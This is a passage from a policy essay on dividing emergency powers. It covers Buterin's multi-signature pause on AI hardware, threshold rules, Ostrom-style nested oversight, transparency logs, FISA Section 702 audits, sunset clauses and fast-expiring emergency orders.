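Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* divides that kind of authority. He would adopt it only if legal liability turned out to be too weak. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if AI seemed close to causing a catastrophe. It would work like this:

1. Manufacturers put a security chip into all industrial AI hardware, but not into laptops or phones.
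2. Every week, three major international bodies each sign a permit. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The security chip checks for all three signatures and lets the hardware run for another week.
4. If one signature is missing, the hardware stops.

The permit doesn't name a device, so a permit that works on one machine works on all of them. The three bodies couldn't keep an army's machines running while stopping a university's, so the pause would avoid the military exemption that Buterin expects in ordinary safety laws.

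He thinks the pause fits d/acc because it would do little harm until somebody used it and would then restrict everyone equally. Export controls, by contrast, assume that one side can trust itself but not the other. He also expects the nuisance of fetching a permit every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumer devices. This is his weakest argument, since phones and laptops already contact their makers regularly without bothering their users.

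Much central power would remain. If the hardware needs signatures from three bodies to run, any one of them can stop it. A government that controlled one body could threaten to withhold its signature until the others made concessions. Withholding it would also shut down the government's own machines, which is some deterrent, but a country with few data centers would lose little. Manufacturers could hide a back door in the security chip, and a state that makes its own hardware could secretly leave the chip out. Random inspections might catch this, but somebody would have to run the inspections and choose the three bodies.

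A signer can also stop everything by accident. In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's best cryptographers, held an online election in which decrypting the result required key parts from all three trustees. One trustee lost his part. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that nobody could recover the result, and that the association decided to rerun the election with a rule that any two trustees were enough. The new rule tolerates one lost part, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent.

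The table applies such rules to the hardware pause, assuming for illustration that each body mistakenly fails to sign in one week out of a thousand, independently of the others.

| Signatures required | Bodies that can stop the hardware | Bodies that can keep it running | Chance of an accidental stop in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | Any one | All three | 14% |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Any two | 0.016% |
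| 3 of 5 | Any three | Any three | Less than 0.0001% |

Buterin's rule makes sense if running dangerous AI for one week too long is much worse than stopping hospitals' and banks' AI by mistake. Otherwise, a three-of-five rule looks better because it removes each body's veto and almost eliminates accidental shutdowns.

### Who steps in when the parts disagree

Even with a better rule, signers can deadlock or sell their signatures, so somebody has to be able to intervene. Alex Chalmers argues in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* that local control needs a higher layer. He writes about "nested enterprises", a term he takes from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, sums up Chalmers's argument as "bounded decentralisation", which works only inside a framework that can coordinate local bodies and step in when something goes wrong.

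He criticizes activists who want communities to own and run small AI models in place of the large companies. He asks who would count as the community and what would stop a vocal minority from taking it over. The communities would also need someone to pay for computers, set technical standards and settle disputes over data, and he doubts they could arrange this by voluntary agreement.

Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared resources successfully, in some cases for centuries. Farmers in eastern Spain have shared irrigation water for almost a thousand years. Each canal has an association that divides the water and checks on its own members. The Tribunal de las Aguas sits above the associations and settles disputes between them, but it doesn't run the canals. It has met outside Valencia's cathedral every Thursday for at least five centuries. Chalmers would likewise let medical bodies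 judge AI used in medicine, but he thinks states must act, sometimes together, to secure the most advanced models against theft and set limits on dangerous capabilities.

For the hardware pause, the tribunal's equivalent would be a court that could replace a signer but never sign a permit itself. The court would help with lost keys and bribery, but would be less useful against a powerful state that ignored it.

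A reader of Chalmers's essay objects that Ostrom's farmers both use the water and want it to last, whereas taxi drivers asked to judge self-driving cars might call them all unsafe to save their jobs. This is a fair warning about letting professions regulate AI. Catastrophic attacks are a bigger problem for this model, because the tribunal's authority depends on farmers needing water again next year. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, have no such reason to comply. An upper layer that has to stop them needs police, so it also needs checks on its own power. Chalmers says that freedom depends on power having to answer to more than one authority at a time, but he admits that his institutions could not undo the concentration of AI development in a few companies.

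### Secret changes to the rules

Dividing the keys doesn't help if someone can quietly change what the system looks for, as critics of client-side scanning feared. A public log can expose such a change. The agency in charge of a detection list publishes a digital fingerprint of every version in the log. Each entry also includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without visibly changing all the later ones. Phones reject any list whose fingerprint isn't in the log.

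Web browsers already use logs like this for certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity. In September 2015, Google noticed in the logs that a Symantec-owned company had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Anyone holding such a certificate could have tried to impersonate Google.

A log would reveal less about a list of abuse images. Google could recognize its own name, but outsiders can't tell from a hash what picture it represents, so auditors with legal permission to view the pictures would have to check them. If 5 of 500 new pictures were political cartoons, an auditor who checked 50 at random would miss all five about 59 percent of the time, and one who checked 250 would miss them all about 3 percent of the time. So a log can show that the list has changed, but it takes a thorough, independent audit to show whether the change was legitimate.

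Auditors also depend on people recording what they do. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, puts the number of foreigners at hundreds of thousands a year. The agencies also collect messages between those foreigners and Americans. Analysts who search for an American's messages are supposed to get approval, write a justification and keep a record.

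In March 2026 the court that supervises the program objected to software filters that let analysts find Americans' messages without doing any of this. According to *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a WIRED report, the court approved another year of collection anyway. The administration did not release the ruling by its own September deadline.

Meanwhile the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a hearing that over 99 percent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a commentary by critics of the program, points out that searches made with the filters escaped both the audits and the annual count. If analysts logged 10,000 searches and ran another 5,000 through the filters, an honest audit of the log could find 99 percent compliance and miss the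 other 5,000 entirely. A court, unlike an auditor, can refuse permission, but this one hears mostly from the government and didn't refuse.

The science-fiction writer David Brin would add the public to the list of auditors. In *The Transparent Society*, Brin (1998) proposes "reciprocal transparency", in which people under surveillance can watch the watchers. In an example from P2P Foundation's *Transparent Society*, if the police use cameras to watch the public, the public should be able to watch police stations. Brin believes that elites will always find ways to look at everyone else, so secrecy laws mostly stop ordinary people from looking back. He also argues that rulers can't spot all their own errors and naturally dislike the criticism that would correct them.

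In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, Schneier (2008) replied that equal exposure doesn't produce equal power. If a policeman sees your identity card and you see his, he can still arrest you. Brin answered, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, that markets, science and democracy all work better the more their participants know. Schneier is right that exposure hurts weak people more than powerful ones, but this is a reason to expose officials more than citizens, which would satisfy much of Brin's demand.

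Estonia similarly lets residents look up online which officials have viewed their records in many state databases. A contact log with this feature would have made it harder for a ministry to look up a journalist's friends unnoticed. But the police can't let a suspect see that they are investigating him, so the feature needs exceptions. An official who wanted to misuse the log would try to use one.

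### Whether emergency powers expire

A law with an expiry date, or sunset clause, ends unless lawmakers renew it. Some emergency powers do lapse, but lawmakers renew many others.

| Power | Expiry date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler's power to make laws without parliament (1933) | 1937 | Renewed in 1937, 1939 and 1943 |
| Canada's power to arrest terrorism suspects preventively (2001) | 2007 | Lapsed, but Parliament restored it in 2013 |
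| Britain's power to restrict terrorism suspects' movements (2011) | 2016 | Renewed for five years |
| Britain's temporary Covid powers (2020) | 2022 | Mostly lapsed |
| Section 702 in the United States | June 2026 | Lapsed, but collection continued |

British lawmakers have often renewed counterterrorism powers with little debate. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that in 2003 only four members of the House of Lords, including the responsible minister, spoke about renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In 2016 a House of Commons committee debated restrictions on suspects' movements for 32 minutes, and one member complained that nobody had told the committee how well the restrictions had worked. The 2016 renewal may still have been justified. PSA Parliaments' *Sunset clauses in anti terrorism laws* (2016) notes that the Home Secretary had imposed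 six new orders in the previous three months, so she evidently found the power useful. But *Approach with Caution* (2021) argues that without effective review, sunset clauses can help make emergency powers permanent.

Canada provides a stronger case for expiry dates. Opposition parties outvoted a minority government and let its anti-terrorism powers lapse. A witness later told a parliamentary committee that terrorism prosecutions had continued without those powers (openparliament.ca).

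In June 2026 the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up a House-passed renewal of Section 702, and the law expired a week later. But court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the director of national intelligence told Congress the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected. According to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), officials want Congress to renew the law before January, when a new Democratic majority could demand stricter limits. The expiry date has at least given critics of the law some bargaining power.

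Five cases are too few to show how often emergency powers lapse, but in these five the powers ended when the danger had clearly faded or the government couldn't count on a majority. Expiry dates therefore protect most against function creep in a working democracy and least against capture, because someone who has taken over the state can usually control the renewal vote too.

Engineers could build the expiry into the system itself. Buterin's weekly permit works this way, and a similar lock might suit surveillance better than AI hardware. For example, a contact log could erase its own decryption key unless three independent bodies signed every week. Any one honest body could then end the surveillance by refusing to sign. If a body lost its signing key, the public would lose a health service, but nobody's freedom would be restricted. The lock would not affect copies that officials had already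 made.

### A government that can compel every keyholder

Splitting a key among five officials gives little protection if one government can imprison all five. German police got the Luca app's data without threatening anyone. Keyholders should live under different governments, preferably ones that are unlikely to help each other. If using the key takes three of the five keyholders, and no country has more than two, a government would need help from abroad to use it.

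A government can also bypass the keyholders by ordering the manufacturer to change the software. In early 2025 Britain reportedly issued a secret order requiring Apple to give it access to encrypted backups for which only the users had keys. Apple stopped offering that kind of encryption to British customers. Dividing the keys did not protect those customers, although they could tell from Apple's public withdrawal that something had changed. The safest design is one like DP-3T, because it leaves no list to hand over.

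Foreign keyholders are useful only while separate governments exist. If Bostrom's global governance were a single body with police powers everywhere, it could compel every keyholder. A treaty among states that kept their own courts and police would avoid this, but it would have more trouble making every state take part, which was the reason for global governance.

### An emergency that allows only minutes

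Dividing control of a defense slows its response. If one of Buterin's three bodies refused to sign, AI hardware could still run for up to another week. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes, far too fast for international bodies to vote on a response.

One solution is to let a single body act at once but make its orders expire quickly. British ministers can issue emergency regulations without waiting for a vote. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, both Houses must then debate and approve the regulations, which lapse after 30 days in any case. Against a worm, a duty officer might block the traffic that spreads it, and the block would end after 24 hours unless a majority of the keyholders extended it. The rule would also have to stop the officer from reissuing the order each time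 it expired.

Even a short mistake can be expensive, as it was when CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update for 78 minutes. If the officer has a few minutes, she should first try the block on a small share of the network.

This arrangement suits blocks and pauses, which people can undo, but it doesn't suit reading. If an officer opens a contact log for an hour, she will still remember what she saw after her permission expires, and she may still have a copy. Emergency rules can therefore safely give one body more freedom to block than to read. Some searches can't wait, such as a hunt for a person carrying a stolen pathogen. For those, the system could let the officer ask about one named person, record the question in a log she can't edit, and notify that person once the danger has passed.
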